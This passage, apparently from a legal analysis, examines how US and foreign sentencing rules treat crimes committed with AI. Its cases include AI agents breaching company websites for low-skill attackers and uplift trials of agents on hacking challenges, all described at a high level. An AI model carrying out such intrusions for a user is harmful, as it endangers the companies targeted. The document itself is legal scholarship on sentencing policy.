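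RAND published these results on May 28, 2026. Four weeks later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. Their instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they stepped in only when a process froze. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the trial had worked for up to eight hours with chatbots from 2025 and mostly failed.

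Sperisen and colleagues ran the agent themselves, so they did not directly show that novices would succeed. Nobody was defending their practice systems, either. But the person did so little in their test that it is hard to see what a novice could have got wrong, apart from installing the software.

The two RAND studies raise the question of which date to use when comparing the defendant's skill with the public's, which the commentary leaves open. Suppose a hacker broke into a similar system by hand in October 2025 and is sentenced in 2027. At the time of the crime, hardly anyone without training could have done it, even with a chatbot. By the sentencing, anyone who can install an agent may be able to. The date of the crime seems the better choice, because the rule is about the advantage the defendant had over other people when he used it. His lawyer would prefer the later date, and a judge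 who relied on her own sense of what ordinary people can do would probably use that date without noticing.

### Offenders who needed little skill

One real case was reported in October 2026. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, was searching for copies of Cairn, an open-source AI platform, that users had left exposed on the internet. He found about two dozen that were being used maliciously, and he could watch the users at work. One Chinese-speaking hacker had broken into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, according to Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026).

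The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. From September 25 to mid-October, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites, and a successful break-in typically took them about 23 hours. Fagerland estimated the total cost at $5,000, or about $50 per success. In one case, the agents found no flaws in a company's main application, then looked for related systems and discovered a subtle flaw in one of them. Fagerland, who has worked in security for almost thirty years, said it was "not script kiddie stuff," meaning it was not the work of amateurs who run other people's programs.

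Reuters, which reported the story, could not establish how much data the agents had taken, and Deere said it had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. It is also unclear how much the hacker knew. The short instructions set out preferred tactics, which suggests some background, but leaving the platform open for a stranger to watch suggests some carelessness.

A case from June 2026 gives better evidence on the offender's ability. Researchers at OALABS recovered more than 1,000 sessions from a server that an attacker had used to run AI agents against companies, 14 of which he breached. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, his prompts were often vague and showed little skill, and the agent did the research, wrote the code and checked whether it worked.

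Some criminals use the same tools just to work faster. A Russian-speaking group used the coding tool Cursor in attacks on seven companies, and many of the commands failed until the hackers refined their instructions. An executive at Gambit Security, the firm that uncovered the attacks, estimated that the tool made the hackers 30 to 50 percent faster, according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*. If the hackers already knew how to do the work, using AI did not make their skill any less special.

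These cases came to light partly because the offenders carelessly left records where researchers could find them. The cases show that people with little skill can now commit serious computer crimes, but not what share of those crimes such people commit.

### Whether directing an agent is a skill

There is some evidence that people with more expertise get more out of AI agents. Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, ran a three-day hacking contest and compared 120 teams that used agents with 958 that did not. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reported that the strongest teams gained most from agents, by a factor of up to 4.1, while less-skilled teams did worse with them than without. Hack The Box attributed the gains to how well people could direct agents, check their output and apply judgment to the hardest problems. In another of its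 contests that year, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*.

The teams chose whether to use AI, so the comparison isn't controlled. A company that sells training also has an interest in finding that training still matters. The contest problems were designed to test professionals, and many real targets are much easier.

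If the result holds, it supports treating skilled direction of agents as a special skill, but mostly because it draws on older knowledge. Recognizing that an agent's report of a break-in is wrong, for example, requires an understanding of networks. The new skills, such as writing clear instructions and splitting up a task, probably take weeks to learn, which is closer to Godman's one week with PageMaker than to Petersen's years of hacking.

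People who build the agents have a stronger claim to special skill. Lin, Jones and colleagues compared AI agents with professional testers on a large university's live network and found that purpose-built agents could outperform 90 percent of the testers (*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals In Real-World Penetration Testing*). Building such an agent plainly takes special skill, but running one may not. In the October case, the people with the rarest skills had made the models and the platform, and none of them took part in the crime. Cairn's author has said that the platform was not designed for hacking. Section 3B1.3 applies to a defendant who used a special skill, and if the tool is good enough, there may be no such defendant.

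### Four people and one fraud

Suppose four people each steal the same amount by emailing a company, posing as its suppliers, and asking it to pay into a new bank account.

An engineer who fine-tunes a language model to write the emails very probably has a special skill, whether a court looks at her degree, her years of practice or how few people could do the same. She also used that skill, so the dispute would be over whether it significantly facilitated the crime. Her lawyer could show that a public chatbot writes equally convincing emails, so her work on the model gained her nothing. Prosecutors could answer that the model produced thousands of emails cheaply, or copied one supplier's style better than a chatbot would. In the Second Circuit, they would need to show only that her skill raised the chance of success.

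A novice who asks a public chatbot for the same help has no special skill, so the adjustment does not apply. A prosecutor might argue that he "used" the software's special skill. This reading strains the text, and under it Godman would also have received the increase, because his program did things that once took a trained printer. Oddly, the novice gets no increase even though AI helped him far more than it helped the engineer, and he might not have managed the fraud without it.

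Now suppose the engineer uses the novice's chatbot instead of her own model. She still has the skill, so the question is whether she used it. If her prompts look like his, the Sixth and Eleventh Circuits should refuse the increase, because they distinguish having a skill from using it. The Second Circuit might not, since it upheld Kimber's increase on the ground that his training had informed one choice. Prosecutors there could argue that she knew which model to choose and which answers to distrust. A judge needs only to find it more likely than not that she used her skill, and might infer that from her degree. Her best evidence against that inference would be the novice's chat log, which would show similar prompts from someone without her training.

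The last of the four is a novice who gives an agent a goal and lets it run for days. The agent researches the company's suppliers, writes the emails, sets up the false websites and answers the victims' questions, while the novice approves its steps and pays the bill. A person who did all the agent's work might well have a special skill, and prosecutors will be tempted to attribute the quality of that work to the novice.

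The First Circuit's reasoning in Prochner's case encourages this, because it allows a judge to infer from the nature and extent of a defendant's skill that he taught himself. That inference was reasonable when the person at the keyboard had to have written the code, but it fails if an agent wrote it. The records of his AI sessions are better evidence, and they may be unusually complete. A few vague prompts would show that he had no special skill, while months of detailed corrections might show that he had acquired one. Even then, the D.C. Circuit would refuse the increase if he had learned it only for the crime.

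Calling an AI agent more than a tool doesn't help the prosecution. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) argues that criminologists should treat AI agents as entities with agency. If a court thought of the agent as something like an accomplice, the novice would resemble a fraudster who hires an engineer, and the fraudster doesn't get the special-skill increase either. The fraudster might get the increase for leading a crime, but the novice wouldn't, because the commentary to that section counts as participants only people who are criminally responsible.

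| Offender | Has a special skill | Used it | It helped significantly | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who fine-tunes a model | Very probably | Yes | Yes, unless a public chatbot would have done as well | Probably |
| Novice with a public chatbot | No | No | Not applicable | No |
| Engineer with the same chatbot | Very probably | Depends on her prompts and on the circuit | Hard to prove | Doubtful |
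| Novice who directs an agent for days | Probably not | Only if he learned to steer it | Possibly, if he did | Probably not |

### Ways to define the skill

The results in the table partly depend on what makes a skill special, and there are several candidates.

*Training* is the easiest to prove, from transcripts, certificates and job records, and the Fifth Circuit leans toward it. AI doesn't affect it, because someone with a degree in machine learning still has that degree after software takes over the work. This is also its weakness, since a court that relied on credentials would keep raising sentences for training that no longer gave the offender any advantage.

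Courts could instead look at *how hard the skill is to acquire*, which best explains the decisions on computer skills. Prosecutors would need evidence of how long an ordinary person takes to reach the defendant's level, from an expert witness, the length of typical courses or the defendant's own history. AI complicates this measurement because people may learn faster with an AI tutor and may also need to learn less. It might take two years to learn to write a given program but an afternoon to learn to get it from an agent. A court would have to say which of these it is measuring, and Godman's case suggests it should be the time needed to learn to use the tool.

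*Rarity* is closest to the commentary's wording, but hardly anyone measures it, and in practice judges rely on their own idea of the Eleventh Circuit's average person off the street. Uplift trials could measure rarity by testing what one group can do with a search engine and what another can do with current AI tools. But no trial will have tested the defendant's exact task, and the conditions behind RAND's first results had changed by the time of its second study.

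Courts could also ask what the defendant could have done without the tool. This would distinguish a novice who relied on an agent from an expert who used the same agent to save time. The evidence would be the defendant's earlier work, chat logs and testimony from colleagues. But defendants would have a strong incentive to understate their skill, and a judge could hardly make them take a skills test.

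The deeper problem with this test is that nobody works without tools. An engineer who fine-tunes a model could not do it without software libraries that other people wrote. The test therefore has to allow some tools and exclude others, and the line between a library and an agent will get harder to draw. The test also ignores how common a skill is among the public, so someone who can write a simple web page unaided would pass. It works better for deciding whether a defendant *used* a skill than for deciding whether the skill is special. For that second question, the most workable of the four tests is how hard the skill is to acquire, provided that courts measure the difficulty as of the time of the crime and assume the tools that ordinary people had then.

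### Whether courts must follow the definition

All of this assumes that courts must apply the Commission's definition. Section 3B1.3 itself refers only to "a special skill," and the whole definition is in note 4 of the commentary.

In *Stinson v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court held that courts must follow the commentary unless it is inconsistent with the guideline, a plainly wrong reading of it, or contrary to the Constitution or a federal statute. The Court took this rule from its cases on how far judges must defer to an agency's reading of its own regulations. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), it tightened the rule for agencies. Judges may now defer only if the regulation is still genuinely ambiguous after they have used all the ordinary tools of interpretation. Even then, the agency's reading must be reasonable, represent its official position, draw on its expertise and reflect its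 considered judgment.

*Kisor* did not mention the sentencing guidelines, and the appeals courts disagree about whether it applies to them. The Third, Sixth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits apply it, according to *The Devil Is in the Deference* (2025), a law review article. The Fourth Circuit held in *United States v. Lenair Moses* that *Kisor* left *Stinson* in place. Courts that take this view note that *Kisor* concerned an executive agency, while the Sentencing Commission is in the judicial branch, as ArentFox Schiff's *Who Gets the Last Word?* explains. They also think only the Supreme Court can overrule its own precedent.

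The dispute matters here because five of the nine main rulings on computer skills come from circuits that now follow *Kisor*, and all nine are older than *Kisor*. The judges who wrote them took note 4 for granted.

A court applying *Kisor* would first have to decide whether "special skill" is genuinely ambiguous. The phrase is certainly vague, but that may not be enough. In *United States of America v. Timothy Riddy*, a drug case, the Third Circuit held that a trial court should not have used the commentary on the leadership increase without first finding the text ambiguous. It thought the words at issue, "manager" and "supervisor," were clear enough, so the factors listed in the commentary did not apply, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel notes. "Special skill" might have a plain meaning too, though judges can easily differ on such questions. In a 2024 Ninth Circuit case, the majority found the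 phrase "large capacity magazine" ambiguous and followed the commentary, while Judge Bea thought it was unambiguous.

If "special skill" is ambiguous, note 4 would probably survive, because it is a reasonable reading of the phrase. If it isn't, judges would have to apply the ordinary meaning, and several things could change for AI cases:

- The requirement of substantial training would lose its main support. The Ninth Circuit called it indispensable in Lee's case, but it comes from the note. An unusual and practiced ability to direct AI agents might then count even if nobody needs a course to learn it.
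- The comparison with the general public would also be open to argument. "Special" implies a comparison with someone, but the text does not say with whom. A defendant could argue that it means unusual among people who commit the same crime, which is close to the D.C. Circuit's concern that every PCP maker would otherwise get the increase.
- The list of professions would go, and with it the certainty that chemists qualify and the argument that a skill must resemble theirs.

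Under a plain-meaning approach, a novice who uses a chatbot should still avoid the enhancement, because in ordinary speech a person who asks a machine for an email has not used a special skill. An engineer who fine-tunes a model should still qualify. The approach would mainly affect people in between, such as hobbyists and experienced users of agents, and it is hard to predict whether they would become more or less likely to receive the enhancement. It may also change fewer sentences in practice than in theory. In *Riddy*, the appeals court concluded that the trial judge would have reached the same result without the commentary.

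The Supreme Court took up the question in *Beaird v. United States*, the case of a Texas man who had pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a felon. The Justice Department agreed with him that *Stinson* no longer sets the standard, so the Court appointed a private lawyer, Anthony Dick, to defend *Stinson* (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Taps Ex-Alito Clerk To Defend Sentencing Deference*, 2026). The government's view is that *Kisor* has replaced *Stinson*, according to *SCOTUS Appoints Amicus to Defend Stinson Deference*, from the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation. The National Association of Federal Defenders (2026) asked the Court to go further and tell judges how strictly to apply *Kisor*'s limits.

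At the argument on October 13, 2026, the justices seemed reluctant to weaken the commentary. Some worried that thousands of prisoners would ask for new sentences, according to Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary*. Justice Gorsuch worried that deferring to the Commission would leave a "pretty big hole" in the Court's recent decisions against deferring to agencies, but his colleagues appeared less troubled, according to Law360's *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?*. The Court does not appear to have ruled as of early December.

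The Commission could make the dispute irrelevant to special skill by moving the definition from note 4 into the text of section 3B1.3, which courts must follow when calculating sentencing ranges under either standard. It moved the general definition of loss in fraud cases into the guideline text in 2024, after the Third Circuit had refused to follow the commentary. An amendment could also settle what the note leaves open, including the date as of which courts should compare a defendant's skill with the public's, and whether to assume that the public has AI.

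## Punishing the use of AI, or sophisticated methods, instead of skill

Under section 3B1.3, a novice who lets an AI agent run a fraud for days will probably get no sentence increase, while an engineer who fine-tunes her own model for the same fraud probably will get one. Lawmakers who dislike that result can base the increase on the use of AI or the complexity of the scheme instead of the offender's skill. The United States has considered an AI-use enhancement but not adopted one, and it has had a rule on complexity for years. Italy, Brazil and Peru enacted AI-use enhancements in 2025.

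### The comparison with firearms

The American proposal came from a speech at the University of Oxford on February 14, 2024. In *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks*, Monaco, then the second-ranking official in the Justice Department, noted that US courts have long given heavier sentences for crimes committed with guns, because guns make crimes more dangerous. "Like a firearm, AI can also enhance the danger of a crime," she said. She said prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences, where the law allowed it, for offenses that the misuse of AI had made "significantly more dangerous." If existing sentence increases proved inadequate, the department would ask for new ones.

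In the same speech she argued that the law needed little change. She said identity theft using AI is still identity theft, and she recalled Judge Frank Easterbrook's 1996 warning that a separate body of law for the internet would make as little sense as a "Law of the Horse." She was talking mainly about which acts are crimes, so this does not contradict her promise of longer sentences. But Easterbrook's point also applies to sentencing. If AI lets a fraudster steal more money, the loss table already raises his offense level.

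Five months later, in its annual letter to the Sentencing Commission dated July 15, 2024, the Justice Department (2024) recommended that the Commission consider a new adjustment in Chapter Three of the guidelines, which contains section 3B1.3 and applies to almost any crime. The adjustment would cover a defendant who used AI to prepare for an offense, commit it, or try to avoid getting caught, "regardless of whether special skill was required to use the AI" and however simple the use was. The department thought this would "send a valuable early signal" while the Commission continued to study the matter. The letter did not propose a number of levels or define artificial intelligence.

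In her speech, Monaco had promised stiffer sentences for crimes that AI made significantly more dangerous, but the adjustment proposed in the letter required only that the defendant had used AI. Section 3B1.3 is stricter than the proposal, since a skill counts only if it significantly facilitated the crime or its concealment.

The department's complaints about other guidelines in the same letter are a good argument against this part of its proposal. It wrote that guidelines should help courts separate the most serious conduct from the less serious. It objected that the drug guideline adds the same two levels for a gun with six bullets as for one converted into a machine gun, and that the human smuggling guideline treats smuggling six people the same as smuggling 24. The department's AI adjustment would likewise treat a fraudster who had a chatbot correct his spelling the same as one who cloned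 the voice of a victim's daughter.

The comparison with guns is also weak because a loaded gun adds a risk of death to almost any crime, whoever holds it, so a judge can presume the danger. Even so, the drug guideline's commentary makes an exception when it is clearly improbable that the weapon was connected to the offense, as with an unloaded hunting rifle in a closet. The danger AI adds depends much more on how the offender used it, which is a reason to require more proof of a connection than the gun rules do, but the department asked for less.

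### What a rule on using AI would cover

Thomas's short article *Disincentivizing 'work smarter not harder'*, published in a student-run law journal, raised the concern that the adjustment could cover lawful but dangerous uses of AI as well as malicious ones, and that the line between them was unclear. Her examples were two attacks on New Year's Day 2025. In New Orleans, Shamsud-Din Jabbar allegedly surveyed the area beforehand with Meta's AI smart glasses. In Las Vegas, Matthew Livelsberger allegedly got information about quantities of explosives from ChatGPT before a vehicle blew up.

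Both men died, so no court sentenced them, but a judge would see the two cases quite differently. Jabbar used the glasses to take pictures without holding a phone, which any small camera would have let him do, and it is doubtful that the AI in them contributed anything. Livelsberger asked a chatbot for information about explosives, which is much closer to what Monaco had in mind, although a judge would still want to know whether a search engine would have given him the same answers. Under the department's wording, both men used AI in preparing an offense.

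The word "preparation" makes the rule especially wide. Search engines now answer many questions with AI-written summaries, and phones use AI to sharpen photographs and transcribe speech. A burglar who looked up a shop's opening hours could qualify for the increase. Prosecutors would not ask for it in every such case, so their choices would decide who got it, and defendants might have to bargain over it in plea negotiations.

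The obvious fix is to borrow the test from section 3B1.3 and require that AI significantly facilitated the crime. Of the four imaginary fraudsters who all sent false supplier emails, the novice who relied on an agent for everything would then get the increase most easily, because he could have done little without it. The engineer who used the same chatbot only to save time might get no increase. The skill rule gives the opposite results, so a guideline with both adjustments could raise the novice's sentence for relying on AI and also raise the engineer's for having the skill to work without it.

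Punishing the use of AI instead of skill may be defensible if the aim is to discourage people whom AI newly enables to commit crimes. It is harder to defend on grounds of blame, because depending on a tool does not make a thief more blameworthy. A better argument from blame is that some uses of AI, such as imitating a relative's voice, are cruel or especially deceptive, and a rule could name those uses instead of the technology.

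### What the Sentencing Commission did

The Commission did not adopt the department's proposal. The summary in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Proposed 2026 Guideline Amendments Published December 2025* (2025) covers drug offenses, economic crime, rehabilitation and several other subjects, but does not include an increase for using AI. The amendments that the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) adopted unanimously on April 16, 2026, which took effect that November, did not include one either.

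The current agenda does not name an AI-use enhancement either. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Register Notice of Final 2026-2027 Priorities* begins with a general evaluation of the guidelines as they approach their 40th anniversary, then lists the Commission's own rules of procedure, new legislation and case law, disagreements between circuits, and "other miscellaneous issues." The Commission could take up AI under that last item in the cycle that ends on May 1, 2027, but it has not said that it will.

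Meanwhile, the U.S. Sentencing Commission has approved an increase for using a different technology, drones. In August 2026 it voted to add section 3B1.6 to the same part of the manual as the special-skill adjustment. The Commission's *Amendment to the Sentencing Guidelines (Preliminary)* (2026) adds four levels if the offense involved the use of a drone. The increase is six levels if the defendant is convicted of an offense to which a new statutory penalty for drone use applies, or if the parties agree to treat the case that way. That penalty doubles the maximum sentence for the felony or adds five years to it, whichever increase is smaller. Unless Congress intervenes, the rule takes effect on March 15, 2027.

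A first offender at level 20 has a sentencing range of 33 to 41 months, which using a special skill raises to 41 to 51. Using a drone would instead raise it to 51 to 63 months, or 63 to 78 with the six-level increase. So from next March, using a drone, which almost anyone can learn to fly, will add at least twice as many levels as using a chemist's or a lawyer's training.

Congress ordered the drone increase in the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the defense authorization law for 2026, and left the Commission little choice about the numbers by setting minimums of six levels for the more serious category and four for the rest. Congress could order an AI-use enhancement in the same way, whatever the Commission thinks of the idea. If it does, two features of the drone rule would be worth copying. Possession alone is not use, and if the drone is the only basis for two different increases, the judge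 applies only the larger. But unlike a drone, AI is not a physical object with a statutory definition, and people can use it without noticing.

### Bills in Congress

The pending bill closest to the department's idea is the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced in November 2025. It would raise the possible fines for mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering to between $1 million and $2 million, and it specifies maximum prison terms of 20 to 30 years when the offender used AI, according to *New legislation targets scammers that use AI to deceive* (2025), from Lieu's office. Policy Soup's *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* shows referral to the House Judiciary Committee as the bill's latest stage.

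The bill would change prison terms less than it seems to. Mail and wire fraud already carry up to 20 years, or 30 if the crime affects a bank, and bank fraud carries up to 30. Raising these maximums would not change most sentences. For example, a first offender whose wire fraud caused an $800,000 loss has a sentencing range of 37 to 46 months, well below the 20-year limit. The larger fines would matter for offenders who still have money. Critics of the bill doubt that harsher penalties will do much about fraud networks abroad, as Biometric Update's *Congress moves to confront the rise of deepfake fraud* reports.

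Other bills use different methods. The QUIET Act would require callers to disclose AI in robocalls and raise the penalties for some violations, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). H.R. 7786, the AI Fraud Accountability Act, would create a separate crime of deceptive digital impersonation, with up to three years in prison, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 7786*. Unlike a sentencing increase, a separate crime has to be proved to a jury. In May 2026 the House Financial Services Committee approved several bills on fraud involving new technology. One of them, H.R. 2152, would require federal agencies to write a strategy on AI-powered fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Advances Bills to Mitigate AI-Driven Financial Fraud* (2026).

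Congress has already legislated on one kind of AI misuse without treating AI as making the crime worse. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, in force since May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether the images are real or forged. The maximum sentence for publishing an image of an adult is two years in both cases. For threats to publish, the maximum is two years if the image is real and 18 months if it is forged, according to the Commission's notice in the Federal Register (2025). Congress presumably thought that exposing something real was at least as bad as exposing something invented. A general enhancement for using AI would reverse that ranking for threats involving AI-made images.

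### The sophisticated-means enhancement

The guidelines already let judges punish complicated methods, regardless of who used them or with what tool. Five guidelines contain such a rule: one for fraud and theft, three for different tax offenses, and one for money laundering. For fraud and tax offenses, "sophisticated means" refers to "especially complex or especially intricate" conduct in committing or hiding the crime. The commentary's examples include shell companies and offshore accounts. In fraud cases, the defendant must also have intentionally engaged in or caused the sophisticated conduct.

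Outside money laundering, the sophisticated-means enhancement adds two levels, and if the result is still below level 12, the judge raises it to 12. This matters a great deal in small cases. A computer fraud that costs the victim $5,000 starts at level 6, where a first offender's range is zero to six months. A finding of sophisticated means raises it to level 12, where the range is 10 to 16 months. A finding of special skill would raise it only to level 8, where the range is still zero to six months.

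Judges often apply the sophisticated-means enhancement. In fiscal year 2024, they applied the provision that contains it to 977 people, or 20 percent of those sentenced under the fraud and theft guideline, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Proposed Amendments on Economic Crimes Guidelines*. The same provision also covers moving a scheme to another place to evade the authorities and running a substantial part of it from abroad. About 74 percent of the 977 received the increase specifically for sophisticated means. That is roughly 720 people, or one in seven of those sentenced under the guideline. By comparison, at most 1,077 people received the special-skill adjustment the following year, across all federal crimes.

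The case for a separate AI increase is weaker if a quarter or more of the AI-assisted frauds in federal court already meet this test. Nobody seems to have counted them, but several common features of such frauds, including networks of fake websites and accounts under invented names, look much like the commentary's examples.

The Commission has heard the opposite complaint, that judges apply the enhancement to commonplace technology. In a December 2025 notice, it proposed two options to address that complaint and a Justice Department request for a single adjustment covering all crimes. The first would have moved the rule into a new section 3C1.5, which would apply to any federal offense. The second would have left it in the five guidelines and rewritten the definition.

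Both options used the same new definition, under which means would be sophisticated if they involved "a greater level of complexity than typical for an offense of that nature." An offender could achieve that complexity by "using advanced or emerging technologies," but the Commission suggested two alternative limits on this, in brackets. The first would count the technology only if the offender used it in ways that everyday users do not routinely employ. The second would require the offender to use it in a more specialized, elaborate or unusual way than an ordinary user would.

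The bracketed limits would have added something like a skill test to the rule on complexity. The engineer who fine-tunes a model would qualify because she uses it in a more specialized way than ordinary people do, while the novice who asks a public chatbot for an email would not. The novice with the agent is a harder case. He gave it a goal and approved its steps, as people ordinarily do with agents, but the scheme it built may still have been more complex than most frauds, and the use of technology was only one way to meet the definition.

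His best defense would be the requirement that he *intentionally* caused the sophisticated conduct. If he asked the agent to get an invoice paid, and it set up three false companies without being told to, he may have caused their creation without intending it. A judge could answer that he saw what it was doing and let it continue. The Commission also put this requirement in brackets in the new section 3C1.5, which meant that it was considering a version without it. Under that version, the novice would be responsible for sophisticated conduct by his software even if he didn't intend it.

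Comparing the crime with a typical one also has the advantage that, as more fraudsters use AI agents and such schemes become typical, the increase stops applying to them without any amendment. But judges see only the frauds that reach their own courts, so a judge who had never seen a case involving an agent would think the first one extraordinary. The Commission asked the public whether it should give guidance on what is typical and on which technologies count as advanced or emerging.

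None of these proposals became law. The rejected ideas included eliminating the sophisticated-means enhancement, according to Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda*. The Commission set aside several of the larger proposals for the rest of that cycle without a vote, according to Steptoe's *The Inflation Adjustment 2026 Sentencing Amendments Explained*. The old definition remains in force, and it refers to offshore accounts and telemarketing offices but doesn't mention AI.

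### Italy, Brazil and Peru

Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since October of that year, added the use of AI to the criminal code's list of circumstances that can aggravate any crime. It applies only if the AI system was an insidious means, because of its nature or how the offender used it, or if it hindered the defense of the public or the victim, or made the consequences of the crime worse. The sentence can increase by up to one third, as is normal for such circumstances in Italian law, but a judge can weigh the increase against mitigating circumstances and cancel it out.

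The Italian code already uses the old phrase "insidious means" for murder, alongside poison. The phrase fits a cloned voice quite well, since the victim has no reason to be on guard, but it would not fit an AI spelling checker. The Italian rule is therefore closer to Monaco's speech than to the letter that followed it. The rule's weak point is its last condition. If AI makes a fraud bigger, the judge may already have set a higher sentence because of the larger loss, and would then count the same harm twice.

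The law also raised the sentence for interfering with someone's political rights by deception from 1–5 years to 2–6 years if the offender used AI to deceive. It made it a new crime, punishable by 1–5 years in prison, to cause someone unjust harm by spreading AI-falsified images, video or voices of them that could pass as genuine.

Brazil chose a much narrower rule. Its Law 15.123 of April 2025 covers only the crime of psychological violence against women, which carries six months to two years in prison and a fine. The sentence goes up by half if the offender used AI or any other technology that alters the victim's image or voice. Someone who forges a humiliating picture by hand in an image editor gets the same increase as someone who generates it with a model. This rule avoids arguments over what counts as AI and ties the increase to a particular wrong against the victim.

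Peru, by contrast, made the use of AI a general aggravating circumstance in Law 32314, also from April 2025. Judges there divide the legal range for a crime into thirds and sentence an offender with aggravating circumstances and no mitigating ones in the top third. If the crime carries four to eight years, that offender gets at least six years and eight months, while an offender with neither kind of circumstance gets at most five years and four months. Of the three, this is the closest to what the Justice Department wanted, and its effect can be far greater than that of adding two offense levels.

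Criminal laws do not normally apply to conduct before they took effect, and serious cases take a year or more to reach judgment. Courts in these countries have therefore had little chance to decide how much use of AI is enough to increase a sentence, which may be the hardest question in Peru.

### What happened to the rule on computers

The United States has tried something similar with computers. In 1995, when the internet was new, Congress told the Sentencing Commission to increase sentences for people who used computers in crimes involving sexual images of children. At the time, the increase singled out offenders who could reach many more people than those who sent pictures by mail. The guideline for possessing and distributing such images still adds two offense levels if the crime involved a computer.

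The increase soon applied to almost everyone sentenced under this guideline. In *United States v. Dorvee* (2010), the Second Circuit noted that it had applied in 97.2 percent of sentences in 2009. A decade later the figure was still above 95 percent, according to the Commission's 2021 report on these offenses. The Commission concluded that four of the guideline's six increases, which together add 13 levels, covered conduct so common that they applied in the vast majority of cases.

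An increase that applies to everyone works like a higher base offense level. It no longer separates worse offenders from the rest, and judges who think the whole range is too high start to depart from it. In fiscal year 2019, only 30 percent of people sentenced for these offenses received a sentence within the guideline range, and most of the others received less. The computer increase is only one reason, since the other increases have had the same problem. The Commission has known about the problem for many years, but the two-level increase remains, partly because Congress was involved in creating it.

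A December 2025 notice from the U.S. Sentencing Commission listed 13 increases in the manual for using a computer or an online service. One of them, for publishing private information about officials, went unused, and the Commission deleted it in November 2026. The best-known one became nearly useless because it applied to everybody who committed the crime it covers. An increase for using AI seems much more likely to have this second problem. Computers took about fifteen years to become universal in that one kind of crime, and AI is spreading faster and into all kinds.

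An AI-use enhancement would be better with an expiry date. Congress or the Commission could adopt it for five years and require a new decision to renew it, informed by figures on how often judges had used it. The drone rule has no expiry date.

### Encryption

Since 2004, a general rule in France's criminal code, Article 132-79, has raised the maximum sentence if the offender used encryption to prepare or commit a crime, or to make it easier. A maximum of three years or less doubles, five years becomes seven, ten becomes fifteen, and thirty becomes life. The increase does not apply to an offender who gives the authorities the unencrypted messages and the keys at their request.

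In 2004 a criminal who encrypted his messages had usually made a deliberate effort to do so. Popular messaging apps now encrypt messages by default, so anyone who plans a crime with a friend by phone may meet the French rule's condition without thinking about it. Still, the French rule does less harm than the American rule on computers, because it raises only the maximum sentence and judges are free to ignore the increase.

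The exception for offenders who hand over their encryption keys would be the most useful part for AI. Encryption mainly harms the investigation, and handing over the keys repairs that harm, so the increase no longer applies. An AI rule on concealment could make the same exception for an offender who gives investigators his session logs, or the modified model and the data he trained it on. Handing these over would do little to repair the harm if he had already used a cloned voice to empty someone's account.

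Under a 1999 Virginia law, a person who willfully uses encryption to further criminal activity commits a separate misdemeanor, punishable by up to twelve months in jail on top of the sentence for the main crime. A defendant whose phone encrypted his messages automatically can argue that he did not use encryption willfully. The Justice Department's proposal on AI has no equivalent requirement.

| Rule | What triggers it | Effect on the sentence |
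|---|---|---|
| US proposal on AI, 2024 | Any use to prepare or commit any offense, or to avoid capture | Not specified |
| US rule on drones, from March 2027 | Use of a drone in the offense | Four or six levels |
| US rule on computers, images of child abuse | Use of a computer | Two levels |
| Italy, AI | Insidious use, weaker defense or worse consequences | Up to one third more |
| Brazil, AI | Altering a woman's image or voice in psychological violence | Half as much again |
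| Peru, AI | Use in the offense | Can move the sentence to the top third of the range |
| France, encryption | Use to prepare or commit the offense | Higher maximum only |
| Virginia, encryption | Willful use to further a crime | Separate crime, up to 12 months |

### Sentences in AI-assisted crimes

American judges can take AI into account without a special rule, and the streaming-royalty case against Michael Smith is a good test of how much the existing sentencing guidelines would miss. In September 2024, federal prosecutors in New York accused Smith, a musician from North Carolina, of collecting more than $10 million in royalties for songs nobody was listening to. According to the indictment, he obtained hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and had thousands of automated accounts play them billions of times. He allegedly used so many songs because billions of plays of only a few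 would have looked suspicious.

AI was therefore central to the alleged scheme and helped Smith hide it. On the indictment's figures, the current guidelines would start a first offender at level 7 for wire fraud and add 18 levels for the $10 million loss, giving a range of 57 to 71 months. The fake accounts and the enormous catalog would probably count as sophisticated means, which would raise the range to 70 to 87 months. Adding two more levels for using AI would raise it to 87 to 108 months, but would punish him for the catalog a second time. The loss would add far more levels than either increase.

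An aggravating factor can also have little or no effect if the maximum sentence for the crime is low. Dazhon Darien, the athletic director of a high school in Maryland, used AI to fake a recording in which the principal seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The recording spread widely in January 2024, and the principal received threats. In April 2025 Darien accepted a conviction for disrupting school operations, without admitting guilt, and a judge sentenced him to four months in jail, out of a maximum of six. An AI-use enhancement within that limit could have added at most two months. A new crime of harmful impersonation, like the Italian one, would have made more difference.

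Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old with no background in information technology, used generative AI services to write a malicious program. In October 2024, the Tokyo District Court sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four years, so he would serve the time only if he offended again.

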